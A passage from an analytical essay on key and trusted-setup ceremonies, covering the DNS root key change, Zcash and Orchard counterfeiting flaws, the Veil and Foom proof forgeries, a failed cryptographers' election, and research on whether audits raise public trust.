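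APNIC's representative is also concerned that both sites are in the United States. If the US government restricted access to them, representatives from other countries might be unable to attend, even though ICANN spread the fourteen places around the world. He asks whether ICANN should open a site elsewhere, for instance near its offices in Geneva or Singapore, and says this could improve the system's legitimacy as well as its resilience. The current ceremony cannot resolve this concern, which is about who has authority over the buildings rather than what happens inside them.

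### The story of the seven keys

The seven representatives at each site cannot switch the internet off or restart it. Their metal keys open boxes containing cards, which activate a device that signs lists of other keys. If this process stopped, names would continue to resolve normally until the prepared signatures ran out, and then people who use validating resolvers would have trouble. The popular claim that seven people hold the keys to the internet probably takes its number from the seven representatives at each site.

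The operators have spent years correcting myths about the ceremonies. In *Key change*, the technology journalist Mary Branscombe (2026) recalls that when IANA invited her to an interview in 2026, she expected "a plea to bust the myths", but IANA wanted to discuss the coming change of key. The headline on her article for The Stack still described the procedure as "covert", and the summary below it began with "The secret group that keeps the internet secure". The accompanying photograph, credited to IANA, shows the participants at work.

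People close to the ceremony use the same language, partly in jest. LACNIC's representative refers to the "so-called 'key to the Internet' in my possession" and remarks that the mystery around the event has inspired fiction and documentaries. ICANN has published an explainer titled *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies*. Guards, retina scanners and metal keys make better television than a signed list of public keys. Features meant to show openness seem to have given many people an impression of secrecy.

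The designers divided up the tasks so that safety wouldn't depend on the virtue of seven remarkable people. The seven-keys story attracts attention, but people who believe it think that safety does depend on their virtue. This is a problem for the idea that a ceremony teaches the public why it can trust a system.

ICANN's argument for openness has a similar tension. *Inside the Room* (2026) claims that comparable organisations hold such events in secret and that ICANN pioneered holding them publicly to promote transparency and trust. It later describes the ceremony's effect on most users as "invisible, which is exactly the point". Both statements can be true if openness is for the engineers who install trust anchors and the governments that might otherwise want control of the root. Ordinary users would then be relying on these groups' judgment without knowing it.

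### A jammed safe

In February 2020 the lock on one of the safes failed, and ICANN had to postpone the fortieth ceremony. APNIC's representative remembers a delay of two days. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the official list, dates the ceremony to Sunday 16 February. Every ceremony in 2019 took place on a Wednesday or Thursday, so the delay may have been three or four days.

The delay did not threaten the naming system, because the ceremony was to sign lists for the quarter starting on 1 April, more than six weeks away, and there was a second site in Virginia. It was embarrassing that the organisers could not open their own safe. But the incident was a mild test of the design, and the result was rather encouraging, since they repaired the fault, held the ceremony and told people what had happened.

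### Keys by courier

The pandemic was a harder test because it stopped the representatives from travelling. ICANN had an emergency plan, but according to APNIC, nobody had expected a virus to trigger it. LACNIC's representative received a FedEx envelope during lockdown, put his metal key inside and took it to the post office. The envelope also contained a sheet of numbers, which he had to confirm during a ceremony he attended over Zoom.

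ICANN also held fewer ceremonies and signed more at each. It used the KSK to sign lists for three quarters on 23 April 2020 and for three more on 11 February 2021, which would normally have taken six ceremonies. These two ceremonies were more than nine months apart, and the next was eight months later, in October 2021. Resolvers received valid signatures throughout.

The operators accepted weaker witnessing so that signing could continue. Normally, ICANN's staff control the safes and the representatives hold the keys to the boxes inside. Once representatives had mailed their keys to ICANN, staff had both, and keeping them separate depended on how ICANN divided the keys internally. Remote witnesses could follow the script and confirm numbers, but they could not handle a bag to examine its seal. The HSM worked without the representatives in the room, so LACNIC's claim that they are necessary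 is too strong.

ICANN's choice was sensible. If the lists had expired, validating resolvers would have rejected the root's data, and a large part of the internet would have stopped working for their users. Nobody has reported any misuse of the key during this period. But the episode shows that the operators considered continuity of service more essential than physical presence when they couldn't have both, and the public had little say in that decision.

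The pre-signed lists also carried a risk. A signature that will become valid in eight months is difficult to withdraw if somebody steals the corresponding ZSK before then, because resolvers will accept the old list as long as its dates are valid.

### An obsolete device

The next disruption came from a supplier. ICANN had planned to replace the KSK in 2021. In slides on the Finnish network operators' site nog.fi, Roy Arends of ICANN attributes the delay first to the pandemic and then to the hardware. Participants generated a new key, KSK-2023, at a ceremony in April 2023 and imported it at the second site in July. ICANN abandoned the key before using it because the HSM model that held it had reached the end of its life.

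HSM makers design their devices not to release a key, which also makes it hard to move a key to another maker's product. According to ICANN, the upgrade to new HSMs "necessitated generating a brand new cryptographic key". The participants generated KSK-2024 on 26 April 2024 and imported it at the other site in July. Resolvers began to rely on it in October 2026, five years later than originally planned.

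These transfers also show that the key must leave the HSM in some protected form, since it is held in both California and Virginia. The statement by LACNIC's representative that the key "never leaves the HSM" is a common simplification. IANA's list shows several devices at each site, including dedicated backups introduced in 2025 and 2026. Witnesses therefore have to be satisfied that ICANN made every copy on purpose and that none is missing from the count, which is much harder to see on a livestream than whether only one copy exists.

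IANA (2026) reports that the audit of the root KSK for the period ending in November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception. At one audit a year, that record covers the jammed safe, the posted keys and the abandoned KSK. An exception in this kind of audit is a departure from the organisation's stated controls, and ICANN could deal with all three events under procedures it already had or adopted. The record is good evidence of discipline, but Power would add that it provides little evidence about whether the controls were the right ones.

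### How a new key reaches the resolvers

Changing the KSK is much harder than changing a ZSK, because every validating resolver in the world must replace its trust anchor and ICANN controls almost none of them. In the standard method, ICANN adds the new key to the root's list of keys and signs the list with the old KSK. A resolver that finds the new key there waits at least 30 days, checks that the key is still on a validly signed list, and then adds it to its trust anchors. The wait gives ICANN time to react if someone who has stolen the old key tries to add a false new one.

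KSK-2024 entered the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was due to take over. The KSK changes all fall on the 11th of a month because that is when the second slot of a quarter starts, after the busy first slot in which Verisign replaces the ZSK.

A resolver that follows this method relies on the old key's signature and a waiting period. It does not check whether the new key was created on camera or by one engineer in private, so the ceremony can matter only to the people who decide whether to keep the root's key in their software. Resolvers that don't update themselves keep the old key until someone installs the new one, by hand or through a software update.

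### The postponement of 2017

ICANN planned its first KSK change for October 2017. Participants in the August ceremony signed lists for the last quarter of that year on schedule, but in the autumn ICANN postponed the change for a year because of evidence about resolvers.

Some resolvers had recently begun reporting which trust anchors they held by sending the root servers a query containing the keys' identifying numbers in hexadecimal. A query for "_ta-4f66-9728", for example, means that the resolver trusts keys 20326 and 38696, the KSKs of 2017 and 2024. Verisign (2026) recalls that in 2017 these signals came from a relatively small population of resolvers and were noisy. Some resolvers reported trusting keys that had never been used at the root.

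ICANN therefore had a new key that its ceremonies had created and used as planned, but it could not tell how many people would lose internet access if it switched to that key. It made the change on 11 October 2018. According to *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a report on the 2026 change in the German newsletter Domain Brief, ICANN announced four days after the 2018 change that there had been only minor disruptions, which operators quickly fixed. The postponement may have been unnecessary, but nobody could have known that from the data available in 2017.

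### What the measurements showed before October 2026

Eight years later, the reports from resolvers looked much better. In March 2025, up to 90% of reporting resolvers had adopted KSK-2024. In July 2026, ICANN put the figure above 95% and said that adoption had closely followed the 2018 pattern. These percentages cover only resolvers that send reports, and APNIC points out that many do not, and that a single resolver may serve millions of people or just one laptop. In 2025, about 0.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the original KSK, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

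APNIC tried to count people instead. It places small tests in online advertisements, and the browser that loads one looks up specially constructed names. For one name, a resolver that supports the test answers normally if it trusts key 38696 and returns an error if it doesn't. For a second name, the responses are reversed. Comparing the two results should show whether the resolver supports the test and, if so, whether it trusts the key.

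In April 2026 this method indicated that fewer than 20% of users with validating resolvers had one that trusted the new key. APNIC called the result improbable and looked for faults in the test. The main problem is that a device that receives the test's error message usually asks another resolver. If that second resolver doesn't support the test, it answers normally, which hides the first result.

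On 20 April APNIC made the criterion stricter by adding the reverse test for the new key. The share of users with apparent trust in KSK-2024 fell from 17% to 12%, and 7% now appeared to be behind resolvers that did not trust it. The resolvers themselves had presumably not changed. The extra lookups caused more browsers to drop out of the test, and many of the remaining answers contradicted each other.

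Shortly before the change, one method suggested that nearly all resolvers were ready, but another could confirm this for only a small minority of users. In a later APNIC post, also titled *Rolling the root key*, Huston (2026) was still asking on 9 October, two days before the change, how many resolvers had learned of the new key.

The participants in the August ceremony had established, as well as such things can be, that the right key had signed the right lists. But whether to publish the forward set or the postponement depended on the state of equipment in other people's offices, data centres and homes, which ICANN could not have learned from even a perfect ceremony.

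### The change of 11 October 2026

ICANN went ahead, and on Monday 12 October Domain Brief checked the root's key list and found the new key's signature on it. Google's and Cloudflare's large public resolvers accepted the root's answers, although Google was still serving an older copy of the list with the previous signature. Resolvers may keep such copies for up to two days, so any failures could appear late.

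By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported trouble from the change on the mailing list where DNS operators discuss faults. But an administrator on a forum for the Zimbra mail software wrote that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday, and that email was stuck. An ASUS customer found that their router's software contained only the old key. Branscombe had warned in her September article of a newer version of this problem, AI-written code that sets up its own DNS configuration.

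On 15 October ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, reports that ICANN had also heard of some affected systems, was assessing them and would keep monitoring the situation.

In April, APNIC's test had estimated that 7% of users behind validating resolvers relied on ones that seemed not to trust the new key. If all of them had lost access, more failures would probably have been reported. The method was noisy, so the figure may have been too high, and operators had another five months to update their systems. Many devices also have a second resolver to fall back on, and some operators may have repaired their systems within hours. Forum posts and mailing lists don't include people who just restarted their router or blamed their provider, so the number of failures is unknown.

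Between 2017 and 2026, ICANN became more willing to act on incomplete data, while its ceremonies changed much less. In 2017 it had never changed the key, and noisy signals were enough to make it halt the planned change. By 2026 it had one successful change as a precedent, a higher rate of reported adoption, and signatures ready in case it had to return to the old key. Its confidence came from experience with the resolvers, which careful ceremonies could not provide.

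The old key is still on the list, and ICANN plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027. In April the participants are due to delete it and, the next day, generate KSK-2027 with six new HSMs. ICANN (2026) proposes that the new key use the ECDSA signature algorithm instead of RSA, in a transition that would last until 2030. Resolvers will then need to support the new algorithm as well as learn the new key, so it will be harder for ICANN to judge whether they are ready than it was last time.

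## Failures, and whether the ceremony could have caught them

The jammed safe and the postponed key change embarrassed ICANN, but neither caused anyone to receive a forged answer. Other systems have failed more seriously. Zcash twice ran for years with a flaw that would have let someone create money unnoticed. Hackers emptied two small blockchain services within about a week, and an association of cryptographers could not open the result of its election. Of these, only the blockchain services failed for lack of contributors, and they had none in the phase that mattered.

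### An error in the recipe for Zcash's first parameters

On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company that developed Zcash, noticed a small mistake in a well-known paper while editing a conference presentation. Zcash and several other currencies had based their zero-knowledge proofs on that paper, according to Hackett's *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (2019). The paper's instructions for producing public parameters included generating some values that honest users did not need. The six participants in the 2016 ceremony followed these instructions, so the unneeded values ended up in the transcript. According to The Block's *Zcash Company discloses fixes to counterfeit vulnerability on the Zcash network* (2019), a forger who had the transcript could bypass a consistency check that limited the currency's supply.

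The check depends on keeping public and private data apart. The verifier computes the public data's contribution to the proof. The prover supplies the private data's contribution, with a companion value meant to show that nothing else went into it. In a much simplified version, suppose a valid proof has a public part of 4 and a private part of 7, and the final test is whether they add up to 11. A forger who wants to claim a public part of 9 can lower the private part to 2 and still reach 11. The companion value should reveal this, because the forger has mixed public data into the private part, but the forger can use the surplus values to compute a companion that passes.

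None of this requires the trapdoor, so the honesty of the six participants made no difference. Sixty participants would have published the same surplus values, and a journalist at every station would have seen nothing wrong. Only a closer reading of the mathematics could have caught the error, which was hard to spot even for Gabizon, who had co-written the 2017 paper that describes the ceremony's protocol.

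The company removed the flaw on 28 October 2018 by switching to another proof system, whose parameters came from its second ceremony, and disclosed it on 5 February 2019. Nobody has found evidence of a theft. Zooko Wilcox, the chief executive, told Hackett that very few people understood the cryptography well enough to exploit the flaw and that his team had seen no unusually large transfers, though the team conceded it could not be certain.

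### Whether to leave a dangerous transcript online

The company knew of the flaw for almost eight months before fixing it. At first, only Gabizon, his colleague Sean Bowe, Wilcox, and Wilcox's brother Nathan knew. The company also quietly withdrew the transcript. A forger needed it to attack the currency, but outsiders also needed it to check the ceremony.

This worked partly by luck. Andrew Miller, one of the six participants, later wrote that the risk would have been "a lot higher" if they had done a better job of spreading the transcript. In the same message, reproduced in Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019), he added that anyone who analysed the protocol on paper could have found the flaw.

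Miller's remark is awkward for anyone who recommends public ceremonies. Wang and colleagues want a ceremony's records to stay accessible permanently, and the records of a setup run by a smart contract are practically impossible to remove. If Zcash had used such a setup, the company could not have withdrawn the records, and a forger would have needed only to study the paper.

With more than a billion dollars' worth of coins at risk and no fix ready, the company had good reason to take the transcript down. But a company hiding a rigged ceremony would have done the same, and outsiders could not have told which was the case. Publishing a digest on the day of the ceremony reduces the harm, because outsiders can later check a restored copy against it, but until then anyone without a copy cannot check the transcript. Announcing the withdrawal would have been more honest but would also have shown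 attackers where to look for the flaw.

While the flaw stayed secret, the four insiders had much the same power as someone who had kept the trapdoor. Each could have counterfeited coins without leaving a trace. Neha Narula, who ran a digital currency project at MIT, told Hackett that a person who knows of such a flaw can "pretty easily and anonymously exploit it". In 2016 Wilcox had burned a computer in front of a journalist so that nobody would have to trust him with this power, but two years later he had it again, this time without a witness.

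In November 2018 the company told the developers of Komodo and Horizen, two affected currencies worth $72 million and $22 million when the news broke, about the flaw. It did not tell Bitcoin Private, a rival worth $18 million, which apparently was still vulnerable when the flaw became public. Bowe said there was no responsible way to tell that team, and referred to evidence that someone there had secretly created coins in advance. He may have been right about the team, but the currency's users had no say in the decision.

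No accepted procedure existed for such decisions in 2019. Since then, 21 cryptographers have formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break and inform the people affected. Its members include Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer, two of Zcash's inventors.

### Counterfeiting without a trapdoor

Orchard is a newer pool within Zcash that holds coins whose amounts and owners are hidden. It opened on 31 May 2022 with a transparent setup, so it had no trapdoor and no ceremony. Four years later Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws. On 29 May 2026 Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before, to help him find a flaw that had been there since the pool opened. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that he wrote a complete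 attack and ran it on a private test network, where it produced unlimited counterfeit coins that nobody could have detected.

To spend a hidden coin, the owner publishes a nullifier, a value that marks the coin as spent without revealing which coin it was. The nullifier depends on the owner's key, so each coin should have only one. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Zebra* (2026), the circuit was supposed to multiply a value derived from the key by a known base, then compare the result with the coin's address to confirm that the key belonged to the coin. The programmers had left out a constraint, so a prover could swap in a different base partway through the calculation.

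To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose the base is 4 and the address is 12, so only the key 3 fits (3 × 4 = 12). A cheat with the false key 6 should fail, because 6 × 4 is 24. But if the cheat can replace the base with 2, the product is 12 and the false key passes. Each false key also gives the coin a new nullifier, so the cheat can spend the same coin again with every false key that can be made to pass. The flaw would also have let anyone who had obtained another person's viewing key steal that person's coins, though a viewing key is meant only for seeing incoming payments.

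The response was much faster than in 2018. On the night of 1 June, an emergency change blocked all Orchard transactions, and on 3 June the pool reopened with a corrected circuit. Shielded Labs explained the flaw publicly the next day, six days after Hornby found it. But The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* reports complaints that a few engineers, miners and exchanges had arranged the fix in private.

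In explaining the flaw, Shielded Labs wrote of unlimited counterfeiting, while the Zcash Foundation said that the total supply was never at risk. Both were right, because coins could be counterfeited without limit inside the Orchard pool, but Zcash's turnstile rule lets no more coins leave a pool than entered it. If people put 100 coins into Orchard and a counterfeiter adds 20, only 100 can leave, whether real or counterfeit. The rest of the currency is unharmed, but if the counterfeiter withdraws early, the last honest owners will be unable to withdraw 20 of their coins.

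### What the price and the repair can show

The disclosure coincided with a fall in the price of Zcash's coin. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (2026) reported a 31% drop over 24 hours, much of it within five hours of the announcement. The Defiant, using another source of prices, reported 25%. Price is a rough measure of trust, because some people sell only because they expect others to. It also does not seem to have tracked security, since by 4 June the flaw was gone and Zcash was better protected against counterfeiting than it had been the week before. People had been too confident until they learned of the flaw, and they lost confidence just after the danger had passed.

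After the 2016 ceremony, Wilcox expected doubt to fade the longer the currency ran without a theft. Orchard ran for four years without a known theft, even though the flaw was there the whole time.

Wilcox and colleagues think that nobody exploited the Zcash vulnerability, mainly because it escaped years of scrutiny by some of the world's best cryptographers, so few attackers could have found it. That is plausible for the early years, but weaker for the months before the discovery, when attackers could also use AI models. The three also had an interest in the answer, though they told users not to rely on their assessment or anyone else's. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, wrote that there was no way of knowing whether anyone had exploited it. A reader objected that the planned upgrade would let anyone prove whether this had happened.

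That upgrade, Ironwood, is now running. It closes off the old pool, so owners who want to keep their coins in circulation have to move them out through the turnstile. According to the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy, about 410,000 coins (11%) had reached the new pool by 30 July, and 3.29 million were still in Orchard. Galaxy concludes that any counterfeits are now "permanently quarantined". That goes too far, because the turnstile only counts coins and does not distinguish counterfeits from real ones, so a counterfeiter who moved early would have got through.

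ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* explains that the migration doesn't have to finish for the supply to be sound, because the turnstile enforces the limit. This is true of the total supply, but whether anyone counterfeited coins inside Orchard will remain unknown until almost every owner has tried to move their coins out. Some owners never will, because they have probably lost their keys.

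The developers also set out to rule out a repeat. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reported that the price rose by more than 12% on 7 July after they said they were close to a mathematical proof that Ironwood has no undetectable counterfeiting flaw. AI had cut the work from years to weeks. Such a proof covers the circuit itself, where Orchard failed. Witnesses would have had nothing to watch there, because the fault was in a few lines of published code that anyone could read.

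### Two equal numbers at Veil and Foom

The developers of Veil and Foom collected no contributions to delta, the secret that the second phase of Groth16 builds up. The effect shows in the single equation used to check a Groth16 proof.

A proof consists of three elements, A, B and C. The verifier combines them with four values from the setup (alpha, beta, gamma and delta) and with an element X computed from the public data. Written in terms of the numbers that the elements hide, the test is

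A × B = alpha × beta + X × gamma + C × delta.

An honest prover needs the private data to find an A, B and C that satisfy the equation, but if gamma and delta are equal, a forger can do it without that data. The forger copies alpha and beta from the public verification key and submits them as A and B, then submits the negative of X as C. The last two terms cancel, so both sides equal alpha × beta.

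Suppose alpha is 3, beta is 5, X is 7, and gamma and delta are both 1. The forgery gives 15 = 15 + 7 − 7. If a contributor had changed delta to 4, the same forgery would give 15 on the left and 15 + 7 − 28 on the right, and the verifier would reject it. To make it work, the forger would have to divide by delta, which nobody is supposed to know. (With equal values, the forger doesn't need to know any of these numbers, since a computer can copy an element or reverse its sign without finding out what it hides.)

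The equal values came from snarkjs, a popular program for running these setups. It starts gamma and delta at the same public value as a placeholder, and at least one contributor is supposed to change delta. zkSecurity reproduced the developers' mistake on a small circuit that proves knowledge of two factors of a number. The firm forged a proof for 999 without supplying any factors, and the program accepted it as valid.

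Both verification keys were on a public blockchain from the day the services launched, so the fault was public too. The attacker at Veil made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether in one transaction, inventing a nullifier for each. At Foom, rescuers used the same method before a thief could. They took 99.97% of the tokens on one blockchain in 10 withdrawals, and 99.99% on another in 30. Foom held nearly 300 times as much money as Veil, according to zkSecurity's figures, so almost all the money taken in the two incidents went to the rescuers. Some websites reported the rescue as an attack.

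A single contributor would have prevented this. Even if that contributor had dishonestly kept the secret number, only they could have forged proofs, rather than anyone at all. Adding a first contributor would have improved security here far more than going from 1,114 contributors to 141,416 could in any ceremony. A public ceremony would also have produced a list of contributors, and anyone who checked it would probably have noticed that it was empty.

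Developers could have caught the mistake with less effort by having a program compare the two values. After the attacks, the security firm Dedaub scanned many blockchains for the same fault and found no affected service with significant money or recent activity. zkSecurity admitted that the mistake could have happened to one of its own clients, because clients often don't ask auditors to review the final installation. Users who read that experts had audited such a service would have had no reason to suspect that the installation had not been reviewed, which is close to Power's general complaint about audits.

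### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research had used the online voting system Helios to elect board members every year since 2010, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026). In 2025 one of the three trustees lost the key he needed to decrypt the result. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement that Gutmann posted to a mailing list (*When your security is too secure*, 2025). There was no attacker, and the votes stayed secret, but nobody could count them.

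The main harms were lost time and embarrassment. heise online's *WTF* notes that members had spent a month voting to fill seven posts and now had to start again. The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned. As Turner reported for the technology news site DIGIT, the association replaced Yung with Michel Abdalla, reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. It also lowered the number of keys needed from three to two.

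Adding trustees would have made the failure more likely under the old rule, which required all of them to take part. If each trustee has an independent 2% chance of losing their key, the chance that at least one of them loses it is 5.9% with three trustees and 18% with ten.

Lowering the threshold makes cheating easier because fewer trustees have to collude. Suppose each of three trustees also has a 2% chance of being willing to cheat, independently of the others.

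| Keys needed | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough trustees would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

With these invented figures, the new rule makes a lost election about fifty times less likely and a successful conspiracy about 150 times more likely. That is probably a good trade-off for a professional association whose trustees have reputations to protect.

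The risk was known before the election. *Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017) calls requiring every trustee to take part the most secure option, but warns that a single uncooperative trustee can then make the key impossible to rebuild. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observed that human trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly, in a paper posted on the association's own preprint server a year and a half before the election failed.

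A ceremony could have helped, but only if it was designed to preserve keys. Having witnesses watch the trustees generate their keys would not have prevented a loss that happened later. If the trustees had met again just before voting opened and decrypted a test ballot together, they would have discovered any key already missing in time to replace it without disrupting the election. The root key's operators perform this kind of test whenever they sign, with no extra work. The trustees could also have kept backups, as those operators do, though extra copies would have given a thief more opportunities to steal a key.

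### What a ceremony guards

Ceremonies control who handles a secret and what happens to it afterwards. Set against that task, the failures fall in different places.

| System | What a ceremony guarded, or could have | Where the system failed | What could have caught the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash's first parameters | six shares of a trapdoor | the published instructions | a closer reading of the paper |
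| Orchard | nothing, as there was no trapdoor | a missing constraint in the circuit | a better review or a formal proof |
| Veil and Foom | the secret behind delta | a phase with no contributors | one contributor, or a comparison of two values |
| The 2025 election | three shares of a decryption key | no way to replace a lost share | a lower threshold, a backup or a rehearsal |

Both Zcash flaws were in mathematics or code that a ceremony does not check, and they put far more money at risk than the other two failures. An organisation with a fixed budget should therefore be wary of spending most of it on guards and cameras. Less than two months into his contract, Hornby found a flaw that no ceremony could have revealed.

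### Thefts that would leave no trace

These cases don't show that people seldom keep trapdoors, because a kept trapdoor is harder to detect than the other failures. zkSecurity describes the attacks on Veil and Foom as the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, and neither involved a participant who had secretly kept anything. Anyone with enough patience can find a mistake in a paper or a public key, and a missing decryption share becomes obvious when somebody tries to count the votes. But a kept trapdoor is a file on someone's private disk. The public parameters look the same whether or not it exists, and a proof forged with it looks like a genuine one.

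Years without a reported theft are stronger evidence that none occurred if a theft would probably have come to light. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that someone kept a particular trapdoor and has been using it. If such use had a 90% chance of becoming public, years without a report should lower the sceptic's estimate to about 1%. If it had only a 5% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

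The higher detection rate is realistic for a service like Veil, because depositors notice when a greedy thief empties the pool, but the lower rate is more realistic for hidden coins, at least while the thief takes less than the turnstile allows. Even when a shortfall is detected, its cause might be unclear. If the turnstile ever blocked withdrawals from Sapling, the pool whose parameters came from Zcash's second ceremony, investigators would have to work out whether the contributors had colluded or the circuit had a flaw like Orchard's.

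Doubts of this kind can last for decades. In the late 1990s two engineers at the US National Security Agency generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, which now protect much of the internet's traffic. They held no ceremony, and later nobody could remember exactly how they had made the seeds. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen seeds that gave it a hidden advantage. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who had written the independent software for Zcash's second ceremony, offered a reward for the answer in 2023, and that researchers at Anthropic supplied it on 16 October 2026. They found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that had started from the time of day.

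That answer was possible because the seeds were public, so anyone who found the right method could run it and compare the results. Nobody can clear a trusted setup of suspicion this way, because anyone who managed to rerun the random number generator on a participant's burned laptop would recover that participant's share of the trapdoor.

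## Experiments and surveys on whether visible procedure raises trust

Once a laptop used in a ceremony has been burned, nobody can rerun what it did, so the organisers have to hope that people who watched the ceremony, or heard about it, were convinced. No published study appears to have measured whether they are, either for trusted setups or for the root key. Organisers have relied on argument instead. The Ethereum Foundation, for instance, reasons that a dishonest coordinator could hardly have co-opted or faked every special contributor who documented their work under a real name. An expert might find that persuasive, but it does not show how many users felt reassured.

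Elections are the closest case that researchers have tested. Because ballots are secret, voters cannot trace their own ballots to the final count. They rely on officials who seal boxes, keep logs and count in front of witnesses, and the losing side has a motive to disbelieve those officials. Experiments on open and closed government decisions offer a looser comparison.

In some studies, researchers told people that a procedure exists. In others, they showed people the procedure or studied those who took part in it. A result from one kind of study is poor evidence about the other two.

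### Telling people that a check took place

*Election audits* (2023), a review of the research, found no strong evidence that audits improve voters' confidence, but it also found little research on the question. Officials often assume that audits produce trust. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post Election Tabulation Audit Guide* (2024), for example, says that evidence of a correct count helps the public trust elections, gives legitimacy to the winners and reassures the losers.

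*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether audits raise voters' confidence by surveying 2,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. Everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, and some of these learned how far the audit's count differed from the original. The table shows the change in confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won, compared with people who read nothing about an audit. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.027.

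| What people read about the audit | Change in confidence |
|---|---|
| it took place and the outcome stood | 0.005 |
| the same, and the count differed by 0.02% | 0.060 |
| the same, and the count differed by 1% | 0.055 |

The announcement alone made no measurable difference. Adding a figure for the discrepancy helped slightly, and 1% reassured people about as much as 0.02%. None of the three messages significantly changed whether people thought the election was accurate and secure, or whether they thought officials had counted votes as voters intended. Only two of the nine comparisons were significant, both barely, and those results could easily be due to chance.

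This result counts against Power's account of auditing, which suggests that the public only needs to know that a check took place. But a 2012 experiment by Traugott and Conrad, which Jaffe and colleagues cite, found that telling voters about audits did increase their trust. Part of the disagreement may come from the newer study's comparison group, which read nothing about audits. Some of its members may have assumed that one had taken place.

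Surveys that ask whether people want an audit give more favorable results. Verified Voting (2025), which campaigns for audits, reports that 61% of voters wanted risk-limiting audits in their state after learning about them, and 14% did not. These figures measure support for audits, not whether an audit makes people more likely to believe a result.

### Which audits people prefer

Jaffe and colleagues also asked people three times to choose which of two imaginary counties had the more reliable election result. The counties varied randomly in six ways, including who conducted the audit and how many ballots it covered.

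Publishing the results mattered most, with people favouring counties that posted them publicly and avoiding those that kept them private. People also preferred an audit of 10% of the ballots to one of 1%. The number of discrepancies (0, 10 or 100 ballots) had no consistent effect. Only 10 discrepancies significantly helped a county, which is compatible with Boyle's belief that admitting small faults makes a report more credible.

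On average, people had more confidence in an audit by an outside contractor than in one by election officials. But Republicans and Independents strongly preferred contractors, while Democrats trusted them less, probably because Republican politicians in Arizona and Wisconsin had hired outsiders to re-examine the 2020 vote and Democrats saw those reviews as partisan. An organiser who brings in an independent checker may therefore reassure some people and alarm others.

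The same difficulty could affect election observers. A Council of Europe delegation that observed Estonia's local elections in 2025 praised the authorities for their efforts to make online voting secure and to explain the count. This is not evidence that Estonian voters heard the praise or trusted the result more because of it.

### Rolling dice to choose the ballots

The closest everyday equivalent of a key ceremony is a public meeting where people roll dice. Colorado has run risk-limiting audits statewide since 2017 and holds such a meeting before each one. Members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a twenty-digit number, called the seed. A published program uses the seed to choose ballots, and officials pull these from storage and compare each one with the machine's record of it. Counties must file their machine records before the meeting, so nobody can change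 them to suit the seed.

A small sample of ballots can be enough to check who won, because it takes many wrong records to produce a wrong winner. Suppose the reported margin is 10% of the ballots. Misrecording one ballot shifts the margin by at most two votes, so if the wrong candidate won, the machines must have misrecorded at least 5% of the ballots. Each ballot drawn at random then has at least a 5% chance of exposing an error. The chance that 59 draws all miss an error is at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%, whether the election was in a town or a state. With a 1% margin, keeping that chance below 5% would take 598 draws. If the paper ballots and the machine records disagree, officials draw more ballots, and Verified Voting notes that a wrong outcome is very likely to lead to a full hand count.

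The method fails if a cheat can predict the seed, because they could leave the 59 selected ballots alone and alter the others. Rolling the dice in public guards against that, and it gives viewers better evidence than burning a laptop does. The seed has to be unpredictable only until the roll. After that it can be public, so there is no secret to copy, and a viewer who wrote down the digits can run the program and check whether officials pulled the right ballots.

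The dice are weaker than a trusted setup in one respect. One honest contributor fully protects a setup, but if nineteen of the twenty dice rolls were loaded, there would be only ten possible seeds. A cheat could then leave unaltered every ballot that any of those seeds would select, at most 590 ballots, and tamper only with the rest.

Jaffe and colleagues did not vary how officials chose the sample, and neither did the experiments that showed voters an audit's results, so these studies don't show whether watching the dice reassures anyone. Jaffe and colleagues' finding about sample size is a reason for concern, though. Participants thought less of even a county that audited 1% of its ballots, and 59 ballots out of a million is 0.006%. Nobody had explained the statistics to the participants, but few members of the public will have heard the explanation either.

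### Showing people the procedure

Videos have raised trust more than announcements alone. In *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?*, Gaudette, Hill and colleagues ran experiments with 8,338 people in the ten days after news organisations called the 2022 congressional elections. Participants in Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County watched either a video about their own elections or, as a control, a car advertisement. They rated their trust in elections before and after watching, on a four-point scale from "distrust a lot" to "trust a lot".

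The videos raised trust in people's own state elections by an average of 0.12 points. That is the change one would see if 12 people in every hundred moved up one step and the others stayed where they were. It equals about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The effect ranged from 0.07 in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas. (The paper sometimes calls these figures percentage points, which makes them sound like the share of people who changed their minds.)

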